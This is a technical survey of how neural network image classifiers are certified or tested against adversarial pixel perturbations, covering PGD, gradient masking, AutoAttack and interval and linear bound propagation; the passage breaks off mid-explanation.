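# Certifying neural networks against every perturbation in a set: relaxation methods, attack-based testing and the cost in accuracy

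## What has to be shown: the worst case over a set of perturbations

Robustness certification is the attempt to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a neural network's answer. It draws on machine learning, optimisation and the formal verification of software. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, and most of the changes are slight adjustments to pixels. The older alternative is to test the network with an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change, and report how often the search fails. Both methods produce a percentage that is often called robustness, but proof gives a lower bound on the network's true robustness, while testing gives an upper bound.

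### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The network has layers of neurons between the input and the logits. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In this literature, the function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

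Neural networks can be very accurate on ordinary images and still fail on images that look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer, and for every network and sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise is a poor test for this weakness. Accuracy was still 51% on handwritten digits with so much noise that a person could hardly read them, but changes about one sixteenth as large, chosen by optimisation, reduced it to zero.

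In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that a weighted sum is enough to explain adversarial examples. Suppose a sum has n inputs and weights of average size a. If every input moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εan. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 the sum grows by about 1,000a. If the inputs move in random directions instead, most of the changes cancel, and with weights of equal size the sum typically moves by less than 3a. An ε of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and it was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time.

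### The perturbation set and the margin

A claim of robustness has to say which changes it covers. The perturbation set S(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the claim is about. Usually it is an ε-ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of x, and the two common ways of measuring distance give rather different sets:

- In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest change to any single number. The ε-ball is a box: every pixel may move by up to ε, all of them at once.
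- In the ℓ2 norm, the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ε-ball is round, and pixels share a common budget.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the size of an ℓ2 perturbation. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 grey levels to one pixel, 25 levels to each of a hundred pixels, or 8 levels to each of a thousand. An ε therefore can't be interpreted without its norm and pixel scale.

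Now let y be the correct class of x and write f_i(x′) for the logit of class i on an altered input x′. The margin against a rival class i is f_y(x′) − f_i(x′), and the answer remains y as long as every margin is positive. The statement to prove is

**min [ f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ] > 0, over all x′ in S(x) and all i ≠ y.**

*SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), states the problem in this form, with a separate minimisation for each rival class. A network with ten classes therefore requires nine minimisations per image.

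Here y is the correct class, whereas Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, use the class the network predicts for x. In their version, a positive minimum shows that the prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. On a labelled test set, one can count only the inputs that the network classifies correctly. A system in use has no labels, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Position* that an image an attacker has already altered can carry a valid certificate for the wrong class.

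For a linear classifier with margin w·x + b, the lowest margin over the ℓ∞ ball is w·x + b − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), by the same argument about signs as above. This formula does not apply to networks with hidden layers.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which may lie anywhere in [−1, 1]. This square is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the centre (0, 0). The network computes

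- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2),
- m = c − h1 − h2.

We can read m as the margin between the correct class, whose logit is the constant c, and a rival class, whose logit is h1 + h2. At the centre both neurons output zero, so the margin is c, and the network classifies the centre correctly whenever c is positive.

To find the worst margin over the square, we need the largest value of h1 + h2. Each neuron is either on (its z is positive) or off, which makes four cases:

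1. Both on: h1 + h2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
2. Only the first on: h1 + h2 = x1 + x2, at most 2.
3. Only the second on: h1 + h2 = x1 − x2, at most 2.
4. Both off: h1 + h2 = 0.

So h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, and it equals 2 along the whole right-hand edge of the square, including at (1, 0). **The true worst margin is therefore c − 2**, and the network is robust at the centre exactly when c > 2. With c = 1, the network classifies (0, 0) correctly but (1, 0) incorrectly, with a margin of −1 at (1, 0).

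Leaving c unspecified lets us use the network to compare verification methods. If the best bound a method can prove is h1 + h2 ≤ U, it proves robustness only when c is above U. A perfect method has U = 2. A method with a larger U fails to recognise that the networks with c between 2 and U are robust.

### Why nobody simply computes the minimum

Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, as in each of the four cases above, the network is linear and a linear program finds the minimum quickly. The problem is hard because n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested their solver on prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, which is tiny by the standards of image recognition but already allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their solver avoids most of these patterns, but its proofs around one input point still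 took between 6 seconds and about four hours, depending on the size of the perturbation set.

Cleverness can only help so far, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues argued this by translating a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a ReLU network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every one of a list of clauses such as "a or b or not d". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression

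1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − d))

equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it fails, and it takes one neuron to compute. Build one such neuron per clause and add up the results. The sum can reach the number of clauses only if a single assignment satisfies them all, so a fast and exact method for finding the extreme values of ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT fast. No one knows a way to do that, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

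Because a network's inputs are real numbers, setting every variable to one half would satisfy every clause at once, so Katz and colleagues added neurons to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that this step did not quite work. They also found that the other half of the proof, which places the problem in NP, did not show that a violating input can always be written down in a reasonable number of digits. They repaired both parts, so the theorem stands, and they proved that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, even when the input condition only bounds each input separately, as an ℓ∞ ball does. The two-neuron network has this same form and is easy only because it has so few neurons.

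Sälzer and Lange also show that the hardness comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number has a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs there are. For a particular image, only the unstable neurons, which can be on or off depending on the perturbation, add cases to check. A neuron that stays on or stays off over the whole perturbation set behaves linearly there. Both neurons in the example are unstable.

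Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. Running the network once on such an input proves that it exists, but there is in general no comparably short proof that none exists unless NP = coNP, which is widely believed to be false. Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the true robust radius. These results describe the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to certify.

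### Bounds from two sides

The minimum margin over S(x) can be bounded from above and below. An attack evaluates the margin at selected points in S(x), typically by following the network's gradient towards lower margins. Any value it finds is an upper bound on the minimum. A certificate is a proven lower bound on the margin at every point in the set, including points the attack did not try.

With c = 2.2, the two-neuron network has a true worst margin of 0.2, so it is robust at this input. An attack that stops at the point (0.5, 0) finds a margin of 1.2, which shows only that the minimum is at most 1.2. If a verifier can prove only that h1 + h2 is at most 2.5, its lower bound on the margin is −0.3, which does not prove robustness because it is not positive.

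Every test input therefore ends in one of three states:

- **Broken.** The attack found a point in the set with a margin of zero or less.
- **Certified.** The lower bound is positive for every rival class.
- **Undecided.** The attack failed and so did the proof.

The table below gives the counts for an invented test of 100 images. The second column shows the results for the same network with a stronger attack and a tighter verifier.

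| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong with no change at all | 6 | 6 |
| Right at first, then broken by the attack | 32 | 37 |
| Certified | 45 | 53 |
| Undecided | 17 | 4 |

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network gets right, is 94%. The six images it gets wrong count as broken, since each image belongs to its own perturbation set. In the first attempt, the attack finds no error on 62 images, of which 45 are certified and 17 are undecided. Attack accuracy is therefore 62% and certified accuracy is 45%. Robust accuracy, the share of images that the network gets right over their whole perturbation set, lies between the two. The second attempt, on the same network, moves five undecided images to the broken row and eight to the certified row, which narrows the range to between 53% and 57%.

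In practice, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy can be wide. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) examines a network for handwritten digits whose robust accuracy is at most 48%. A fast verifier certified 14% of the inputs. A slower one, with tighter bounds in principle, certified 22%, partly because its solver failed to converge on some inputs. Running the fast verifier first and the slower one on the remaining inputs certified 36%. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network, and the fast verifier's result alone would have understated the network's provable robustness by more than half.

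Published work uses "robust accuracy" for two different quantities. Maleki and Adibi, following common usage, apply the term to the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, which is a lower bound on accuracy under worst-case perturbations. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes defences that report "robust accuracy" against a set of attacks, which is an upper bound. The same paper points out that different evidence refutes the two claims. One counterexample inside the stated set refutes a certificate, but it does not refute an attack accuracy of 62%, which already counts 38 of every 100 inputs as failures.

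Comparing the two figures is also an easy way to check results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, can never fall below certified accuracy on the same inputs. If it does, or if an attack succeeds on even one certified image, either the software has a fault or the attack and the verifier used different perturbation sets.

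### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. A certificate guarantees robustness only if the verifier is sound. Methods based on lower bounds are sound by construction, because if a lower bound on the true minimum is positive, the minimum is positive too. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either certifies an input or establishes that an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier may fail to certify an input only because its bound was too loose. Cohen and colleagues call the two kinds exact and conservative. Because the verification problem is NP-complete, a complete verifier can take an enormous amount of time, and if it hits its time limit, it leaves the input undecided, just as an incomplete verifier can.

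When an attack finds an adversarial example, one run of the network confirms it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such example exists. Li and colleagues observe that an attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would be a complete verifier.

### Smoothing and Lipschitz networks

Relaxation methods certify an existing network by replacing its exact behaviour with a larger, simpler set of behaviours, over which a lower bound on the margin is easier to compute. Two other families of certificate change the classifier itself. Randomised smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times and answers with the class that the original network chooses most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the winning class has probability at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, with p above one half, then the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within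 an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 the radius is about 1.16. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and it holds only with high probability because p has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Lipschitz-constrained networks give a deterministic guarantee, because each layer is restricted so that the logits can move at most L times as far as the input does. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the certificate from a single run of the network: in the ℓ2 norm, the answer cannot change within a radius of the margin divided by L√2. An ordinary network also has such a constant, but multiplying the layers' constants together usually overestimates it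 so much that the certified radius is close to zero. The restrictions long made these networks perform poorly on large datasets, though *LipNeXt* (2026) has scaled them to billions of parameters and found that accuracy was still improving with size.

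## Running attacks, and what a failed attack shows

Attacks take little compute, and a successful one shows that the network can't be certified for that image, so researchers usually try them before attempting a proof. A failed attack is much harder to interpret.

### Projected gradient descent

Most robustness tests use projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack needs a loss L that grows as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, such as the negative of the margin. For an ℓ∞ ball, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe it in the following way:

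1. Start at a random point x₀ in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the input. Its sign gives the direction in which each pixel has to move to raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, put it back at the edge of the ball. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, often between 20 and 1,000.

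In symbols,

**x_{k+1} = Proj( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) ).**

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Careful testers repeat the attack from several random starts and count the image as broken if any run finds an error. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This probability is e raised to the power of the correct class's logit, divided by the sum of the same exponential over all classes.

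### PGD on the two-neuron network

With c = 1.5 the example network is not robust, because its margin at (1, 0) is −0.5. Suppose we run PGD to lower the margin, starting from (−0.2, 0.6) with steps of 0.25. Only the first neuron is active at that point, so the margin is 1.5 − x1 − x2, and PGD lowers it by increasing both inputs.

| Step | Point | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (−0.2, 0.6) | 1.1 |
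| 1 | (0.05, 0.85) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0.3, 1) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.55, 1) | −0.05 |

In the second step x2 would have reached 1.1, and the projection put it back at 1. The third step finds an error.

The same attack never moves when it starts at the centre, (0, 0). Both neurons receive an input of exactly zero there, where ReLU has a corner, and standard software sets the slope at that corner to zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and after a thousand steps the margin is still 1.5.

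A random start usually avoids this. The gradient vanishes only where both neurons are off, which means x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both negative, or x1 < −|x2|. These points form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which covers a quarter of the square. From anywhere else, PGD moves to the right-hand edge and reaches a margin of −0.5. One random start fails with probability 1/4, and ten independent starts all fail with probability (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million.

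A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed one shows only that this particular search found no adversarial example. With c = 2.2 the example network is robust, and PGD started from the centre does not move and ends with a positive margin, just as it does with c = 1.5. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry between attackers, who need one attack that works, and designers of defences, who have to show that no attack can work.

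### Why the failure rate is usually unknown

Ten failed starts on the two-neuron network would be strong evidence of robustness, but only because we know that the bad triangle covers a quarter of the square. Nobody knows the corresponding share for a large image classifier, and nothing stops it from being close to 100%. Consider a different network, with a single neuron and n inputs that each range over [−1, 1]:

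m = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)).

At the corner where every input is 1, the neuron outputs 1 and the margin is −0.5. The gradient is zero unless the neuron is on, which requires the inputs' shortfalls from 1 to add up to less than 1. The region where this holds has volume 1/n!, and the whole box has volume 2ⁿ. With two inputs, one random start in eight succeeds. With ten inputs, one in 3.7 billion does. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 inputs, so the chance would be far smaller. Trained networks are rarely this hard for PGD to attack, but we can't rule that out for a given network by counting failed starts.

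Rounding can also make gradients useless. Suppose we multiply both logits of the two-neuron network with c = 1.5 by 1,000. Its predictions don't change, so it is exactly as robust as before. But at (0.5, 0) the margin grows from 0.5 to 500, and the probability of the rival class falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to zero, and so does the gradient of the cross-entropy. PGD on this loss can now move only from points where the original margin was below about 0.1. A random start succeeds about 17% of the time instead of 75%, and ten starts all fail about 15% of the time instead of once in a million.

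This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not help an attack find them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same fault in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 81.3% on clean images and 79.7% under a strong form of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which looks like near-perfect robustness. A similar attack on a loss that ignores the scale of the logits reduced its accuracy to 41.2%.

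### Masked gradients in published defences

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used the word "obscurity" for the gap between a network's true worst-case error and the error that a given attack finds. A defence can improve its test result by lowering the true worst-case error or by widening the gap, and you can't tell which from the test result alone.

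Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part.

The way to attack a defence that hides its gradient depends on how it hides it. Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful derivative, such as JPEG compression. Since the compressed image is close to the original, the attack can run the real step on the forward pass and treat it as the identity on the backward pass. Other defences make random choices, so each gradient reflects only one draw. For these, the attack averages the gradient over many draws.

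Uesato and colleagues used a method called SPSA, which needs no gradient. It picks a random direction v whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates the loss at x + δv and x − δv, and divides the difference by 2δ to get the slope along v. Averaging the slope times v over many directions gives the next step. At the centre of the two-neuron network, where PGD is stuck, the estimates from the four possible directions average to exactly (1, 0), which points straight at the right-hand edge. Because SPSA evaluates the loss a finite distance from x, it can get past a flat spot or a corner. A start at (−0.5, 0) with δ = 0.1 would still fail, because both neurons stay off at every point it tries.

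The table shows some of the results, all for perturbations in ℓ∞ balls on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Defence | Data and ε | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generative model cleans the image (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
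| A second network removes the perturbation | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| A coarse code replaces each pixel value, plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |

Some of the original tests were weak because their designers attacked the undefended network and then fed the resulting images to the defended one. The network in the second row had won a competition against attackers who had no access to it. Its cleaning step was an ordinary differentiable network, and running PGD on the two networks together reduced accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues independently support the result in the first row, having reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% with a different method. In the last row, the defence lowered accuracy under attack, since adversarial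 training without the code kept it at about 50%. The defended network had been trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that one.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking that a reader can look for in published results. A single-step attack may succeed more often than an iterative one, or an attack without gradients more often than one that uses them. Random sampling may find errors that PGD missed. The attack's success rate may not rise as ε grows, or may stay below 100% even when ε is enormous.

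The last symptom can even prove that an attack is failing. With ε = 0.5, every image can be turned into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a defence based on error-correcting codes whose reported robust accuracy at this ε was nearly 40%. The attack had therefore missed errors on at least about 30% of the images. The defence's designers had taken the same curve, in which accuracy falls as ε grows, as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

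### AutoAttack

Many of these failures came from badly chosen settings, so Croce and Hein wanted a test with no settings for the tester to choose. Plain PGD keeps the same step size whether or not it is making progress. In their experiments, its loss levelled off after a few steps, often below the best value other runs reached, so a long run did not guarantee a strong attack. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

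AutoAttack combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two older attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD on the margin divided by a difference between logits, so that multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect. It tries up to nine rival classes in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times.

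An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. On one network, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89%, while Auto-PGD with the rescaled margin loss reduced it to zero.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight of those. The accuracy of one classifier for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, fell from 64% to zero. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original figure, which had been obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. Some papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not the large ones.

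AutoAttack became the usual test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as having more than 120 models, each listed with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy. It lists both because other attacks sometimes find errors that AutoAttack misses. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not consider it the strongest possible attack.

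### Attacks designed for one defence

One weakness of a fixed test is that its designers chose it without knowing the defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, using everything about how the defence works. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an attack described as adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and reduced the performance of all of them to well below what had been claimed. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the results do not give a failure rate for defences in general. However, they published the result for every defence they chose, and no single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

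One of the defences was an ensemble of networks that training had encouraged to differ. Its paper reported 48% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, using ten PGD steps of ε/10. With those settings no pixel can travel further than ε in total, so a pixel that starts at the wrong edge of the ball never reaches the other side. The paper also reported other attacks, but several were close relatives of PGD with the same short run. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

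| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| A second attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Repeated runs of the second attack | 0% |

Every figure in the table is a correct upper bound on the same ensemble's robust accuracy, which is zero. Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not change the result, so a tester who checked only that PGD had converged would have stopped at 10%.

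Another defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then switch different neurons on, and the loss varies so erratically that the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points around the image and reduced accuracy from a claimed 50% to 0.16%. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack left accuracy at 18.5% on a network from the paper that proposed the defence.

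Some defences add little or no robustness to the network they protect. One of the thirteen blends each input with other images before classifying it, and its designers reported about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The underlying network scored 42.5% without blending, because it had gone through a form of adversarial training.

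The problem in these older cases persists. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examine defences that add a dummy class for every real one, so that a network for ten classes has twenty logits. Training pushes the network to classify clean images as the correct class y and attacked images as y's dummy class. When the network predicts that dummy class, the system maps it back to y, so the final answer is still correct.

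AutoAttack is designed to push the logit of y below the highest other logit. The easiest way is often to raise the dummy logit for y, but the prediction then still counts as correct. To cause an error, a third logit has to exceed both y and its dummy. Yu and colleagues therefore lower both at once, with more weight on whichever is higher. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the accuracy of one such defence was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under the new attack. For another, it fell from 50.18% to 39.83%. The new attack was more effective even though it took 1,000 steps and AutoAttack took 4,900. AutoAttack combines four different attacks, but this didn't help because they all minimised the same wrong margin.

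### Can the course of an attack reveal its quality?

A tester can't always judge a failed attack by watching its loss as it runs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) compares two adversarially trained versions of a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. One was trained with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. During 20 steps of PGD, their average losses followed similar curves and ended at about 0.39 and 0.44. But when Durgule attacked both at ε = 0.2, one kept 8.35% accuracy and the other 68.24%.

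The contrast is less striking than it looks, because Durgule recorded the loss curves at ε = 0.1. At that size the two networks were about equally resistant, with attack accuracies of 73% and 75%, so we would expect similar curves. The comparison does show that a loss curve recorded at one ε is weak evidence of how resistant a network is at a larger ε.

PGD has a harder path to follow when the gradient changes direction between steps, but this can happen with real resistance as well as with masking. Durgule also measured the agreement between successive gradients, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, yet the second network was more resistant at both values of ε. These results are for one small architecture, and Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so the 68.24% may be too high.

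### When an attack figure is close to the truth

It would be wrong to conclude from all this that attack figures are worthless. Most of the collapses involved defences that had interfered with the attack in some way. Plain adversarial training has held up far better. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of the adversarially trained networks among their nine defences. In Croce and Hein's tests, the ten best CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 all lost less than five points. (That is partly because the ranking uses the AutoAttack result, which pushes networks with large drops further down.)

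Experiments also give a reason to expect PGD to do well on such networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that runs from many random starts ended at different points but with very similar losses and no outliers. Gradient methods apparently could not reach points with much higher loss, if any existed. The paper therefore suggests that a network that resists PGD should resist every attack that relies on gradients alone.

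Later tests of the same paper's networks mostly support this, with small corrections. AutoAttack lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 47% to 44%. On the MNIST network, accuracy was 88.6% under Square Attack and 90.6% under both forms of Auto-PGD, so a random search found errors on about 2% of the images that the gradient attacks missed. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues found that only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA. They took this as a sign, though a "far from conclusive" one, that PGD was near its limit.

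Agreement between attacks is still weaker evidence than a comparison with the true robust error, because two attacks can miss the same errors, as the dummy classes showed. A certificate can limit how many errors an attack could have missed. In Croce and Hein's tests, an MNIST network trained for certification had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its certified accuracy is 93.32%, so AutoAttack could have missed errors on at most 0.64% of the images. Exact search can also check an attack's result. On small certifiably trained MNIST networks where the search finished, Salman and colleagues found that PGD had underestimated the robust error by 1 to 2.6 percentage points.

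In these cases, PGD was measured to come close to the worst case, but only for the network and ε tested. Training for certification also makes a network easier to analyse, so the networks on which anyone can check PGD against the exact answer are not typical of those on which people use it. For the standard and adversarially trained networks in the same study, the exact solver ran out of time on many images. For those images, and for nearly all larger networks, researchers can only assume that a well-run attack comes close to the worst case.

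## Computing a first certificate with interval and linear bounds

Bound propagation passes a description of the whole perturbation set through the network, layer by layer, to compute a lower bound on the margin. The simplest description is a range of values for each neuron. A more precise one bounds each neuron with linear functions of the input.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, or IBP, computes a range for every neuron from the ranges in the layer before. For an ℓ∞ ball, the input ranges run from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the ranges of a layer as a vector of centres μ and a vector of radii r, and proceed as follows:

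1. For the weighted sums z = Wx + b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.
2. The endpoints of each range are l = centre − radius and u = centre + radius.
3. After the ReLU, the range runs from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u).
4. Repeat for each layer. The lower end of the last range is the bound on the margin.

The absolute values appear because a weighted sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is at the top of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the bottom. Step 3 is valid because ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so its smallest and largest values over an interval occur at the endpoints.

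In the two-neuron network, the inputs have centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so every entry of |W| is 1 and both pre-activations have centre 0 and radius 2. They therefore lie in [−2, 2], and each neuron's output lies in [0, 2]. This gives the margin c − h1 − h2 an interval lower bound of **c − 4**, while the true worst-case margin is c − 2.

Bounding the margin directly is better than bounding each logit separately. For example, the correct class might have logit c + h1 and its rival h1 + h2, where h1 is between 0 and 2 and h2 is at most 2. Bounding the logits separately gives a margin of at least c − 4, because h1 can then be 0 in the first logit and 2 in the second. Subtracting the weights first cancels h1, so the margin becomes c − h2 and intervals give a lower bound of c − 2. Gowal and colleagues therefore fold the subtraction into the last layer,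 which adds no extra computation.

### What intervals forget

The interval bound is loose because no input makes both h1 and h2 equal 2: h1 = 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 = 2 only at (1, −1). The interval method bounds each neuron separately, so it doesn't account for the inputs they share.

Wang, Pei and colleagues call this the dependency problem in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). They illustrate it with one input x in [0, 1] that feeds two neurons, 2x and −x. The sum of the neurons is x, which lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic adds [0, 2] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 2]. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes the dependency problem from the wrapping effect, which is the accuracy lost when a box replaces a set of another shape. The example network has both problems. Its possible pairs (z1,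 z2) form a diamond of area 8, and the interval box around them is a square of area 16.

The error can grow quickly with depth, because each layer puts a new box around the old one. Applying the example's matrix W ten times, with no ReLUs, multiplies the input by exactly 32, so every output lies in [−32, 32]. The interval radius doubles at each layer, which gives [−1024, 1024]. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured a similar effect on networks for handwritten digits. To save memory, they used intervals instead of linear bounds for some hidden layers. This loosened the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by up to 792 in one with six.

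Networks can adapt to this weakness if their training loss includes the interval bound, so recent training methods, including the one in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, still use IBP. For networks trained without it, a first certificate usually needs a tighter bound.

### Replacing each ReLU by two lines

One remedy is to carry formulas through the network and put in numbers only at the end. If 2x and −x are stored as formulas, their sum is x and the error disappears. In Wang and colleagues' example of a small steering network, intervals bound the output between 0 and 22, while formulas bound it between 6 and 16. Only the formula bounds are tight enough to prove that the output stays below the limit of 20. The bounds are exact as long as every neuron stays on or stays off. At an unstable neuron, the output is no longer a linear function of the input, so their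 method replaces the formula with numbers.

CROWN, a method from Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps the formulas linear by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. DeepPoly, from Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, uses the same lines. If the pre-activation bounds are l < 0 < u, then for every z between them

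**αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α in [0, 1].**

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of ReLU. Because ReLU is convex, its graph never rises above this line between them. The lower line, αz, never rises above ReLU because it is at most 0 when z is negative, where ReLU(z) = 0, and at most z when z is positive, where ReLU(z) = z. A stable neuron needs no approximation, since its output is always z or always 0 over the whole interval.

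Singh and colleagues keep only one of the two natural lower lines, 0 and z, for each neuron. If p neurons in a sum each kept both, the sum would have 2ᵖ lower bounds, and the number would multiply again at the next layer.

The bound on the margin then comes from working backwards:

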